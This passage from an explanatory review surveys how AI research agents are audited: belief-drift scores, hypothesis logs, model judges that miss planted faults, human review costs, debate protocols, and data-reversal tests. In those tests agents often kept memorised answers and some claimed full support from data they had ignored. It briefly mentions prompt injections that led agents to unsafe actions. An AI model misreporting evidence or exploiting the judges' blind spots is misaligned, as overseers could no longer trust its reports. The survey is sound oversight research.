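Gogleva and colleagues could check whether agents' conclusions changed with the evidence because they knew how each simulated organism worked. When an experiment could distinguish between rival explanations for an organism, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions. In those sessions, they typically ran 16 more experiments before giving a diagnosis, but the diagnosis was correct only 30% of the time. One agent tested an incorrect suspected cause in three ways, and each result counted against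 it. Fourteen experiments later, the agent still named it as the cause, and the agent's cure worked despite the wrong diagnosis.

### Working out what each answer predicts

The researchers then gave models everything in an investigation's log before the diagnosis. When the models also received the two rival explanations and the result each predicted for every experiment, they chose the correct explanation 88–100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to 51–74%. They could find and interpret the decisive result, but had trouble working out what each explanation predicted.

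An auditor can do that step for the agent. In the smoking run, D fell by 8 points and B started at 22%, so B fell more than D only if its 2020 rate was below 14%. The first source gives 13% and the second gives 15%, so they lead to different conclusions. If the second source had given 12%, ignoring it would not have changed the conclusion. Working out this threshold beforehand helps an auditor separate the unused evidence that matters from the repeated figures and file lists that a graph also flags.

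Agents can also revise their conclusions without good reason. When two causes predicted almost the same result, the models identified the experiment as inconclusive only 30–53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually chose the cause whose prediction was slightly closer to the result. An auditor who counts every revision as good reasoning would give them credit for this mistake.

### Testing stated probabilities for drift

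If an agent states how confident it is, an auditor can test its updates numerically. Let b_t be the probability it gives an answer after step t. For a rational agent,

E[b_(t+1) | b_t] = b_t

E stands for the average over everything the agent might find next. New evidence can change the belief a lot, but the possible rises and falls should balance on average, because an agent that expects to be more confident after its next search already has a reason to be more confident now.

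Suppose that before opening the second source, the agent puts the chance that B has the largest fall at 60%. The source has a 90% chance of giving a rate below 14% if B does have the largest fall, and a 30% chance if it doesn't.

| The source gives | Chance | New belief in B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 | 0.54 / 0.66 = 0.82 |
| 14% or more | 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.34 = 0.18 |

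Either result would change the agent's belief, but the average new belief is 0.66 × 0.82 + 0.34 × 0.18 = 0.60, the same as before the result.

Now suppose an agent answers 400 questions, with 100 at each starting belief:

| Starting belief | Average final belief | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | +0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | +0.03 |

High beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the agent seems to be strengthening whatever it believed at the start. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure this tendency by fitting a straight line to the changes:

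change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The score is the slope M, which should be about 0 for a rational agent. Here the change in belief rises by 0.02 for every 0.2 of starting belief, so M = 0.1. Positive scores suggest entrenchment, and negative ones suggest overreaction.

He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, debates about opinions and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. A model judge estimated the confidence expressed at each stage of the reasoning. When models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference.

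In forecasting, models with stronger drift also made worse predictions. But when two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the scores differed clearly from 0. The experiments used older models that reasoned without searching for evidence, so they do not show how a research agent responds to a new source.

### When drift is misleading

An agent that never changes its stated belief passes the drift test, because its changes are all 0 and so M is 0. The smoking agent could state 0.9 for B at every step, ignore the 15% and get a perfect score. The test finds biased updating but can miss a failure to update at all, so an auditor also needs to check whether strong evidence changed the belief.

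A positive score can also result from a poor starting belief. If an agent is too cautious at first, so that the answers it rates at 0.8 turn out to be right 90% of the time, good evidence should raise its confidence on average. An auditor could distinguish this from entrenchment by comparing the agent's starting beliefs with known answers, but often doesn't have those answers.

Errors in measuring the agent's beliefs push the score the other way. Suppose the agent's real belief is 0.6 but a judge reads it as 0.7. The next reading will probably be lower, even if the agent has learned nothing, so a rational agent seems to overreact. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, a study of five models choosing experiments in chemistry, biology and materials science. They still found that the models overreacted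 to new data, especially the first batch.

This seems to contradict He and colleagues, but models in the earlier study mostly reasoned over information they already had, while those in the later one kept receiving experimental results. A research agent does both, so it might grow more confident in an answer through its own reasoning between searches, then give too much weight to the next page it opens.

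Akke and colleagues also compared how far beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell. Movement is usually measured as the sum of the squared changes in belief, and uncertainty as b(1 − b) for a belief b. For a rational agent, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. Suppose an agent's belief goes from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.1 and back to 0.9. Its movement is 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.44, but its uncertainty falls by only 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. A single run can differ by chance, but a gap this large is a good reason to read the steps where the belief swung.

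By contrast, M is meaningless for a single run, because calculating a slope requires many starting beliefs. M can show an agent's general habit, but not whether the agent was justified in keeping the 13%.

### Making the agent log each change

Most agents don't state a probability at every step. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), which requires an agent to log its beliefs as it works.

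The agent gives each hypothesis a starting probability and a reason for it. To change the probability later, it must attach a piece of evidence, say whether that evidence supports the hypothesis, refutes it or is inconclusive, and explain the new figure. If the evidence is a calculation or analysis, the agent must also certify that it is trustworthy. The software stores each entry in a hash-chained log. The agent can mark a hypothesis "supported" only at 0.8 or above and "refuted" only at 0.2 or below. It can shelve any other hypothesis if it gives a reason.

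Takahara and Mizoguchi tested HEP on questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours and why. They compared it with an agent that used the same model, GPT-5.5, but made ordinary plans, and ran each agent three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on belief updates, while the HEP agent regularly moved from evidence to a new belief. Only the HEP agent had a tool for logging beliefs, and each change it logged automatically counted as an update, which makes the difference less impressive. The comparison also didn't measure whether HEP led to better conclusions.

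### Real updating or orderly writing

In some of the logs, the agent does seem to have really updated on the evidence. In one run, its confidence in a plausible textbook explanation started at 0.50 and fell to 0.14 after testing. The agent proposed a revised version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. It then turned to a different explanation that became part of its final rule. The final rules also predicted the preferred structures of compounds that the agent had not examined when it formed the rules.

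But the protocol can't guarantee that a stated belief guided the research. The agent chooses the probabilities itself and certifies its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 finished as "supported". Perhaps these hypotheses were good, or the agent didn't test them hard enough. Hypotheses that combined earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already past the threshold for support. In one run with the weaker model GPT-4.1, the agent ran calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

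A required log is still useful because it gives an auditor definite statements to check. Comparing it with the full list of tool results would expose evidence the agent left out, as in the GPT-4.1 run. An auditor can also calculate how strong the agent considered each piece of evidence. The probability of one hypothesis fell from 0.35 to 0.16, so its odds fell from 0.54 to 0.19. This means the agent treated the evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. Someone who knows the subject can judge whether that was reasonable.

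The agent's next actions provide another check. An agent that logs serious doubt about B and then stops looking for evidence on B has probably not acted on that doubt. Akke and colleagues similarly compared their models' stated beliefs with the experiments the models chose, and found a correlation of 0.76. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that programs or an independent auditing agent could review the evidence, which would at least stop the agent from certifying its own work.

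In the smoking run, the agent could have logged a belief of 0.85 in B, attached the 15% at step 6, called that result inconclusive and left the belief at 0.85. That would satisfy HEP's rules without changing the answer. But the auditor could then challenge the "inconclusive" label, because a rate above 14% would put B behind D.

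## How reliable the checkers are and how much they must check

A check on a record works only if the reader notices the fault. In the smoking run, the reader has to see that E is missing and that 15% contradicts 13%. Long runs produce more text than most people have time to read, so evaluators usually have model judges read the records. To measure how often a judge notices a fault, an experimenter needs records whose faults are already known.

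### Planting known faults

*Time to REFLECT* creates records with known faults by altering good ones. The researchers collected records and reports from research agents and had a language model introduce one fault at one place in each, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators with graduate training confirmed that the edited version contained the fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other serious problem. This gave 140 pairs with a fault in the reasoning, 132 with a fault in tool use and 200 with a fault in the report.

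The edits are small and read naturally.

| Fault | Original | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated search | After reading about one dark-matter experiment, the agent searches for a second | It searches for the first one again |
| Invented evidence | The agent plans an answer about tax rates | The plan now cites a study that the agent never found |
| Wrong citation | Two neighbouring claims cite sources 6 and 7 | The two citations have changed places |
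| False fact | Selenate fertiliser raises selenium in crops | Selenite fertiliser does |
| Bad grammar | "A system … admits" | "A system … admit" |

The judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds only if it gives the original a higher score. The researchers tested 14 judges, and none exceeded 55% overall in any of the three categories. The table shows six of the judges, including the best in each category.

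| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

Ties count as failures in these figures, so a judge that scores at random can get less than the 50% expected from a coin flip. If it picked a random whole number from 1 to 10 for each version, it would tie 10% of the time and score 45%. A judge that gave every version 4 out of 5 would score 0%, even though it never preferred a faulty version. Qwen3-32B's 0% for reasoning therefore probably means that it kept giving both versions the same score. An auditor would still miss the fault in a tie, because the faulty version scores as well as the other.

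Some of the errors the judges missed were harmless, such as "admit" in place of "admits". But the judges also missed many faults that an auditor needs to find. GPT-5.4 detected 10 of the 11 cases in which the agent used the wrong tool, but only 20 of the 54 in which a claim had the wrong source or none.

Planted faults also differ from natural ones. An agent that makes a real mistake often builds on it in later steps, which gives a reader more chances to notice it. In these records, the steps after a planted fault stay unchanged, so the fault may be harder to spot, or easier because it doesn't fit what follows. The percentages are therefore better evidence of which faults judges overlook than of how many they would miss in practice.

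### Reading step by step or side by side

Judges did much better when they scored a single step, or a single passage of a report, instead of the whole thing. These are the results when the judge also had a list of qualities to score:

| Judge | Whole record | One step | Whole report | One passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
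| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |

Part of this gain comes from having the judge score only the step the editor had changed, with the earlier steps as background. An auditor doesn't know which step is faulty, so the judge would have to score every step, and each extra score is another chance for a false alarm.

Some faults are also easier to see in the whole record. When judges could read all of it, they were better at noticing that an agent had drifted off topic or had summarised its findings without asking what was missing. The failure to consider E is probably one of these faults, since each search the agent made looks sensible by itself.

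The most accurate judges saw the original and the faulty version side by side and wrote out their reasoning before choosing. This was also among the most expensive ways to judge. It suits a developer choosing between two runs, but an auditor with only one run has no clean copy to compare it with. Accuracy fell, especially for full records, when judges had to pick the original from a set that also contained four to seven faulty versions.

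Accuracy generally rose with spending, but it rose less for full records than for reports because records are longer and harder to judge. The list of qualities cost little to use and usually helped with reports. With the list, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on single passages rose from 23.2% to 56.9%. On records, the list sometimes made judges worse.

### What human reading costs

Zhan and colleagues had two annotators check the automatic evaluator behind DeepHalluBench and published how long it took. Both annotators had master's degrees and fact-checking experience, and each went through the same 20 runs. An average run contained about 155 actions and 286 claims, which made about 8,800 items in all. At 10 to 20 seconds per item, one pass took 25 to 50 person-hours, or 1.25 to 2.5 hours per run.

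If each annotator made a full pass in each of the three rounds, the whole audit took 150 to 300 hours. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, a single reading of one run costs about $60 to $125, more than the $48.40 average cost of an attempt in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Having a person read a run can therefore cost more than repeating it, although having a model read it costs much less.

A checker can compare a claim with a passage in ten or twenty seconds, but needs longer to find out whether B's second source is more reliable than the first.

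The annotators' agreement was 0.83 on a measure called *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of units on which the two annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose each annotator marked 90% of the units as correct. If they had chosen those units at random, they would have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of all units. A kappa of 0.83 would then mean that they agreed on about 97%.

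People agree less when they have to find the faults themselves. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two annotators compared failed runs with a human solution and listed what had gone wrong. On average, 63% of the errors one annotator listed overlapped with the other's. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the kappa above, but it suggests that one careful reader will miss errors that another would find.

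The audit also shows how much an automatic evaluator can improve with human help. In the first round, the annotators found discrepancies, most of them serious, in 71% of the units they reviewed. After the researchers revised the evaluator's instructions twice, only about 4% of units had discrepancies, all minor. The researchers seem to have used the same 20 runs each time, so the evaluator would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

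### What imperfect flags do to an audit

Suppose 10% of steps are faulty, and a judge catches half of them and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. In 1,000 steps, it flags 50 of the 100 faulty ones and 90 of the 900 good ones. Only 50 of its 140 flags, or 36%, are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of steps that are faulty, s is the share of faulty steps the judge catches and f is the share of good steps it flags.

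| Faulty steps caught | Good steps flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 36% |
| 100% | 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 5% | 53% |
| 50% | 1% | 85% |

Halving the false alarms improves the reliability of the flags as much as catching every fault would. An auditor with little time to follow up flags may therefore prefer a judge that misses many faults but rarely raises a false alarm.

A single flag is no reason to reject a run, because this judge has a 96% chance of flagging at least one step in a run of 30 good steps if its mistakes are independent (1 − 0.9³⁰). The absence of a flag isn't very reassuring either, since 50 of the 860 unflagged steps (5.8%) are faulty, compared with 10% of all steps.

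How likely a flag is to be right depends heavily on what the agent was doing, because agents in TELBench went wrong in 60.5% of spans where they chose between candidates and 2.9% of spans where they searched. If the judge had the same catch and false-alarm rates on both kinds of span, 88% of its flags on choices would be right, compared with 13% of its flags on searches.

Imperfect flags also hide differences between agents. The judge flags 14% of the steps of an agent with 10% faulty steps. It would flag 18% for an agent with 20%, so the second agent makes twice as many mistakes but looks only slightly worse. An evaluator who has measured s and f on a hand-checked sample can correct for this:

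π = (share flagged − f) / (s − f) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.10

Counting only the steps that two judges both flag would raise the share of correct flags from 36% to 74%, but it would catch only a quarter of the faults. These figures hold only if the judges make independent mistakes. Two language models that learned from similar text will often misjudge the same well-written sentence, so the real gain would be smaller.

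### Reading only some of the steps

An auditor who can't afford to read a whole run can read some steps chosen at random. Suppose 5 of 100 steps are faulty and the auditor reads 20. The chance that all 20 are good is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.32

so the sample includes at least one faulty step with probability 0.68. If only one step is faulty, the probability is just 0.20. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to read 45 steps in the first case and 95 in the second.

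These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who recognises only half would have a 0.41 probability of finding at least one of the five. A clean sample is also limited evidence that the other steps are good. If 12 of the 100 steps were faulty, the probability that all 20 sampled steps were good would still be just over 5%.

For a single answer, it's usually better to work backwards from the conclusion and read only the steps it depends on. If the answer depends on 15 of the 100 steps and one of those is faulty, reading all 15 will include the faulty one, while reading 20 of the 100 at random would include it only one time in five. The smoking answer depends on eight smoking rates and the decision to compare only four countries, not on what else the agent read about tobacco taxes.

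But the auditor can misjudge what the answer depends on. An auditor who follows only the links the agent wrote down would never reach the second source on B, because the agent didn't connect it to anything. A random sample also gives a fairer estimate of how often the agent goes wrong in general than the decisive steps do. A sensible compromise is to read all the decisive steps and a few random ones from the rest. If the auditor finds a serious problem in the random ones, they probably misjudged which steps were decisive.

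### Settling a dispute at one step

Theorists have looked for a way to make an opponent find the step that needs checking. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) study a debate between two powerful models in front of a much weaker judge. The judge can consult an *oracle*, a source that answers questions without revealing how it works. The oracle stands for human judgement and can also include outside information such as search results. Because human judgement is expensive, the judge should consult the oracle as rarely as possible.

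In a simple version, one debater, the proposer, writes out a computation of T steps, y_1 to y_T, whose last step is the answer. Each step depends on a few earlier ones. The other debater, the challenger, names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only whether that step follows from the ones it depends on.

The judge needs to examine only one step, however long the computation is, because a wrong answer must have a first wrong step. Everything that step depends on is correct, so the judge can see the mistake without reading the rest, and the challenger wins by naming it. If the proposer made no mistake, every step the challenger could name will pass.

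Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result. Under certain assumptions, the judge can verify any polynomial-time computation (roughly, one whose length grows manageably with the size of the problem) with a fixed number of oracle queries, however long the computation is. The honest debater can win with a feasible amount of work, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The result also covers an oracle that sometimes gives different answers to the same question, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the outcome more reliable.

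On the smoking question, the proposer would list the eight rates, the four declines and the conclusion. The challenger would dispute "B had 13% in 2020", and the judge would open B's page and look for a footnote. A human could make this check in a few minutes without reading the other pages.

### Which assumptions fail in open research

A formal computation has fixed instructions, so the judge can see when a required step is missing. Research has no such instructions. The challenger could still dispute "comparing A to D is enough", and the judge could settle that from the question. But to settle "three searches are enough to conclude that E has no data", the judge would need to know what the searches had missed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could judge correctly if they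 analysed it carefully enough.

The method also needs a good opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate may be unrealistic in assuming two equally able models, one of which is truthful. Two copies of one model might both trust the snippet on B, and then neither would challenge it.

Even an honest challenger may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes such *obfuscated arguments*, in which the proposer splits a problem into many smaller ones and answers all of them. One answer is wrong, but finding it would take more computation than either debater has. In the paper's new protocol, the second debater estimates how likely each answer is to be right, so it doesn't have to name the wrong one. That may help with mathematical problems of this kind. Checking research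 agents involves a more ordinary version of this difficulty, since even DRIFT seldom found where a faulty run first went wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgement as an oracle, a function that gives each question a fixed yes or no. In practice, answers can vary, because experts often disagree about which of two sources to believe and a search engine can return different pages to the debaters and the judge. Repeating the debate can manage random variation, but if a page has changed since the run, every repeat will produce the same misleading answer.

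There is little evidence yet that these methods work as the theory predicts. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) derives a number of queries for the checker that grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem, so doubling the problem adds a fixed number of queries. The paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and leaves open whether debates between real language models would behave this way.

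Chen and colleagues show that a judge can spot-check a single model's work, without an opponent, if the computation is *robust*, meaning its result doesn't change when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose it would take errors in more than 5% of the answers to change the result. If the result is wrong, a random sample of 59 answers will then include an error at least 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁹), whether the run used a thousand answers or a million. The model must also prove that it combined the answers correctly. Their protocols handle this for computations with an exact mathematical description, but somebody has to read the reasoning when the research is written in ordinary language.

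This gives the auditor a test for choosing between random and targeted reading. An average over 500 studies changes little if a few are misreported, so a random sample is reasonable. The smoking answer isn't robust, since changing one rate from 13% to 15% puts D ahead of B. If a result depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all, and no protocol avoids this for all computations.

### Asking a few new questions

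A checker can also look for evidence that the agent never gathered. Wan and colleagues built DeepVerifier, which does this without redoing the whole task. One model summarises the run step by step, listing each source and what the agent took from it. It then compares the agent's behaviour with a list of common failures, such as relying on a secondary source or drawing a conclusion too early, and writes at most three follow-up questions based on this. A second agent looks up the answers on the web, and a judge scores the original answer from 1 (entirely wrong) to 4 (entirely right).

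For the smoking run, good follow-up questions would be "What rate does B's statistics office give for 2020?" and "How far did smoking fall in E?" The second question depends on the first model detecting that E is missing.

The researchers tested the system on answers to the web questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The published percentages are consistent with 90 answers, 42 of them wrong, and the counts below are based on those totals.

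| Checker | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 |
| Without follow-up research | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 |
| Without splitting the problem into questions | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 |

A judge that only read the run never rejected a right answer, but it accepted most of the wrong ones. It caught obvious failures but missed invented facts and overconfident claims. An agent that could search but had no specific questions tended to solve the whole task again, and often repeated the original mistake. DeepVerifier caught the most errors but raised more false alarms. 75% of its rejections were right, partly because nearly half of the answers in this test were wrong. If only 10% had been wrong, and it had rejected the same share of wrong answers and the same share of right ones, 28% of its rejections would have been right.

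Wan and colleagues also returned the verdicts to the agent and let it try again, for up to ten rounds. They report gains of 8 to 11 percentage points on hard subsets, but their detailed results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet vary more than that:

| Questions | Gain after ten rounds | Gain in the best round |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, web questions | 11.1 points | 12.2 points |
| GAIA, all questions | 6.7 points | 7.9 points |
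| XBench-DeepSearch | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |
| BrowseComp | 4.0 points | 5.0 points |

The figures for ten rounds are fairer, because nobody can pick the best round without the answer key. On XBench-DeepSearch, a set of search questions in Chinese, accuracy rose from 41% to 47% in two rounds, then fell back to 41% after the third. False alarms explain some of the drop, since an agent whose right answer is rejected may replace it with a wrong one. With GPT-4.1, accuracy across all GAIA questions rose only 2.4 points after ten rounds.

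An auditor who can't run the agent again gets none of these gains, but can still use the follow-up questions. Three lookups take much less work than a new run, and they can reveal a fault that the record alone doesn't show.

### Live and recorded evidence

A checker's accuracy also depends on what it can inspect. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies this for agents that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. If an agent has to edit and save a note, for example, a screen recording may show the new text, but only the file on the machine can show whether the agent saved it.

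VeriCUA first explores the software, then turns the task into a list of requirements and looks for evidence on each one. It separates *attested* evidence, such as a file or a screenshot taken after the action, from *asserted* evidence, such as the agent's own message that it has finished. VeriCUA can use an assertion to decide where to look, but not to establish that a requirement was met. If the evidence is inconclusive, it can decline to give a verdict.

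With access to the live machine, it did better than a model judge that saw only selected observations from the run.

| Test | Accuracy, simple judge | Accuracy, VeriCUA | Failed runs accepted: judge → VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% | 90.5% | 15.4% → 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 73.4% | 79.5% | 27.9% → 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
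| ScienceBoard | 71.6% | 86.4% | 24.8% → 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

The overall accuracy counts every undecided run as failed. On ScienceBoard, VeriCUA left 30% of the runs undecided and judged 91.6% of the others correctly. This helps an auditor, who can limit human reading to the undecided runs.

Sun and colleagues also tested VeriCUA on recordings, where it correctly judged 82.7% of runs on the website benchmark WebArena and 94.3% on AndroidWorld. The live and recorded tests used different runs, and VeriCUA had to give a verdict on every recording, so the fact that the AndroidWorld figure is higher than the live result doesn't show that recordings are better evidence. On 23% of the WebArena recordings, the evidence was inconclusive and VeriCUA used the judgment it had formed before investigating.

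In a more direct comparison, the researchers varied what VeriCUA could inspect during a live test on AndroidWorld. When it could read files and stored data as well as the screen, it decided more cases without accepting more failed runs. In the paired comparison, a file or a record in an app's storage supported every additional correct decision.

For research agents, live evidence means reopening the cited page or searching for new sources. It helps to show whether the claim is true now, while the stored page shows whether the agent read B's figure correctly. An auditor who has only the live evidence or only the stored page should mark the other question as undecided, as VeriCUA does when a recording stops before the file is saved.

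## What reading a single run cannot show

An auditor who has a complete record of the smoking run and understands every step knows what the agent found and wrote, but not what it would have answered if it had found something else. A conclusion is sound only if different evidence would have changed it, and that depends on runs that never took place.

### Two agents with one record

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that no grader can settle this from one run. Applied to the smoking question, the proof goes like this:

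1. Take any run, with its record and its answer, B.
2. Imagine an agent that produces exactly this record from this evidence, but would answer D if somebody swapped the figures for B and D.
3. Imagine another agent that produces the same record from the same evidence, but would still answer B after the swap.
4. A grader who has only the original run sees the same record and the same answer in both cases, so it must give both agents the same verdict.
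5. The answer depends on the evidence for only one of the agents, so any definite verdict is wrong for the other.

Zhao's argument about incomplete logs has the same form. Asking the agent for longer explanations doesn't help, because both imaginary agents can write the same explanation.

The proof rules out only certainty, since it requires that both agents could exist, not that they are equally common. No finite set of tests can certify an agent either, because two agents could respond identically to the original figures and the swapped ones, then differ when somebody changes C's figures. In practice, an auditor wants to know how much a record or a test should change their estimate of which kind of agent they are auditing. For example, a record that begins "I already know it's B, but I'll look for a source" should change that estimate a lot.

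### Changing the data under the agent

Zhang and Li also measured how often agents' answers depend on the evidence. They used BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about published studies of gene activity in single cells. A simple statistic from the supplied data was enough to answer 22 of the 193 questions. For four of those, the data didn't support the official answer, which left 18.

Each question has three altered versions of the data. One question is which of four genes served as the marker for endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a human tendon. The official answer is PECAM1.

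| Version | Change to the data | Proper response |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Shuffle the cells and genes, rename the donors | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | Change the answer or report that the data can't decide |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 | PAX7 |

The researchers recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each change had the intended effect. They also removed accidental clues. During development, one agent detected a swap because it found an old file name inside a compressed file, so the researchers rewrote all the files in the same way, including the originals. The agents had no web access.

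*Evidence-grounded accuracy* is the share of cases in which an agent answers correctly on the original data, reacts when the evidence disappears, and gives the new answer when the evidence is reversed.

| Agent | Right with data | Right without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
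| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Average of the Claude agents | 95% | 83% | 61% | 41% |

Shuffling the data should not have changed the Claude agents' answers, and it changed them no more often than rerunning the agents did. But when the evidence pointed to a different answer, the agents kept the official one 30% of the time.

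The 41% is probably too harsh because of how the test treats missing evidence. After the researchers deleted PECAM1, Opus noted that the gene wasn't in the data and chose it anyway as "the only option left". Choosing PECAM1 was reasonable, since the other three genes are well-known markers of other cells and the question had no option for "can't tell". When Zhang and Li added such an option, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and in none of the runs with the original data.

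The measure can also be too generous, because it counts any changed answer after a withdrawal as a success. Haiku came first partly because it often changed its answer without mentioning that evidence was missing. If agents must also report the missing evidence to get credit, every agent's score falls to between 17% and 28%.

### How much a record reveals

The same experiment shows that one run's record can still be informative. Each agent had to state how well the data supported its answer. On reversed data, the Claude agents claimed full support in 59% of all runs and in 84% of the runs that followed the data. Since 61% of runs followed the data, the share among runs that claimed full support was

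0.61 × 0.84 / 0.59 = 0.87

Among the other runs it was 0.61 × 0.16 / 0.41 = 0.24. An auditor who read only this statement could therefore revise an estimate of 61% to either 87% or 24%.

Answering from memory is harder to detect in an ordinary audit than in a test with reversed data, where the agent has a contradiction to explain. The original data agrees with what the agent remembers, so it can do a proper analysis that makes no difference to its answer. On the original tendon data, Opus's record looked like a careful analyst's, but Opus kept PECAM1 in all three attempts after the data was reversed. Even on the reversed data, a model judge with the logs and the original answer key usually gave higher scores to the runs that ignored the reversal.

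### Hiding what the model already knows

To test whether the agents' memory was interfering with their use of the data, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the questions with a meaningless code, in both the data and the text. The Claude agents then scored as follows.

| Measure | Real names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Right with data | 94% | 91% |
| Right without data | 87% | 27% |
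| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents did little better than guessing among four options without data, but almost as well as before with it, so they had been able to analyse the data all along. Familiar gene names most likely led them to trust what they remembered. Replacing the names with codes also removes other hints, though, and the models still recognised one study from its description.

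An easier test is to ask the agent the question without giving it any data or a search tool. *DeepStress* (2026) recommends this for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Search agents given only incorrect documents still answered many of those questions correctly, but almost none of the harder BrowseComp-Plus questions.

But an auditor can learn little from this test about whether the model relied on memory in a particular run. In Zhang and Li's experiment, the agents followed the reversed data in 62% of the runs where they had known the answer without data, and in 57% of the others. If the smoking agent's model answers "B" without searching, the auditor still doesn't know why this run ended with B.

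### When an agent should distrust the data

A scientist might be right to reject data that contradict well-established facts. In one reversed file, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment of rod cells was far more active in cone cells. Sonnet concluded that somebody had mislabelled the gene and answered "rods" from general knowledge. Many biologists would do the same, and Sonnet stated that it was setting the data aside.

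Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the official answer never mentioned a conflict. They also point out that some reversals look ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types, and agents followed those only slightly more often (67%). This is a good reply for the runs that never mentioned a conflict, but it doesn't show that Sonnet was wrong about the rods.

The wording of some questions also weakens the test. The tendon question is about which marker *was used* to identify the cells in a published study, and editing the file doesn't change what the researchers did.

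An agent that changes its conclusion with every change in the evidence would also be at fault. In *DRNOISE*, a single plausible document with a false claim often led research agents to adopt the claim on tasks they had previously solved, even though some had already retrieved the records that disproved it. An agent that always believed the latest page would do well on reversed data but badly on the *DRNOISE* tasks. So before running the agent, the test's designer has to work out what the altered evidence as a whole supports.

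With only 18 questions, the 95% interval for how often Opus followed reversed data runs from 39% to 80%, so the ranking of the agents is unreliable. A second method of analysis is defensible for two of the questions, and excluding them raises the Claude agents' rate from 61% to 65%. The gap between accuracy and evidence-grounded accuracy is large for every agent, but it may be a different size for research agents on the open web.

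### Why rereading stops helping

A record is also a limited guide to why a run went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading cannot separate a cause of failure from something that accompanies it. They examined a collection of runs in which hidden instructions had led agents to take unsafe actions. In 84.9% of these runs, the instructions had arrived in a response from an outside service, but 84.6% of the tasks delivered their instructions that way. The 84.9% figure therefore reflects how the designers built the collection and is not evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

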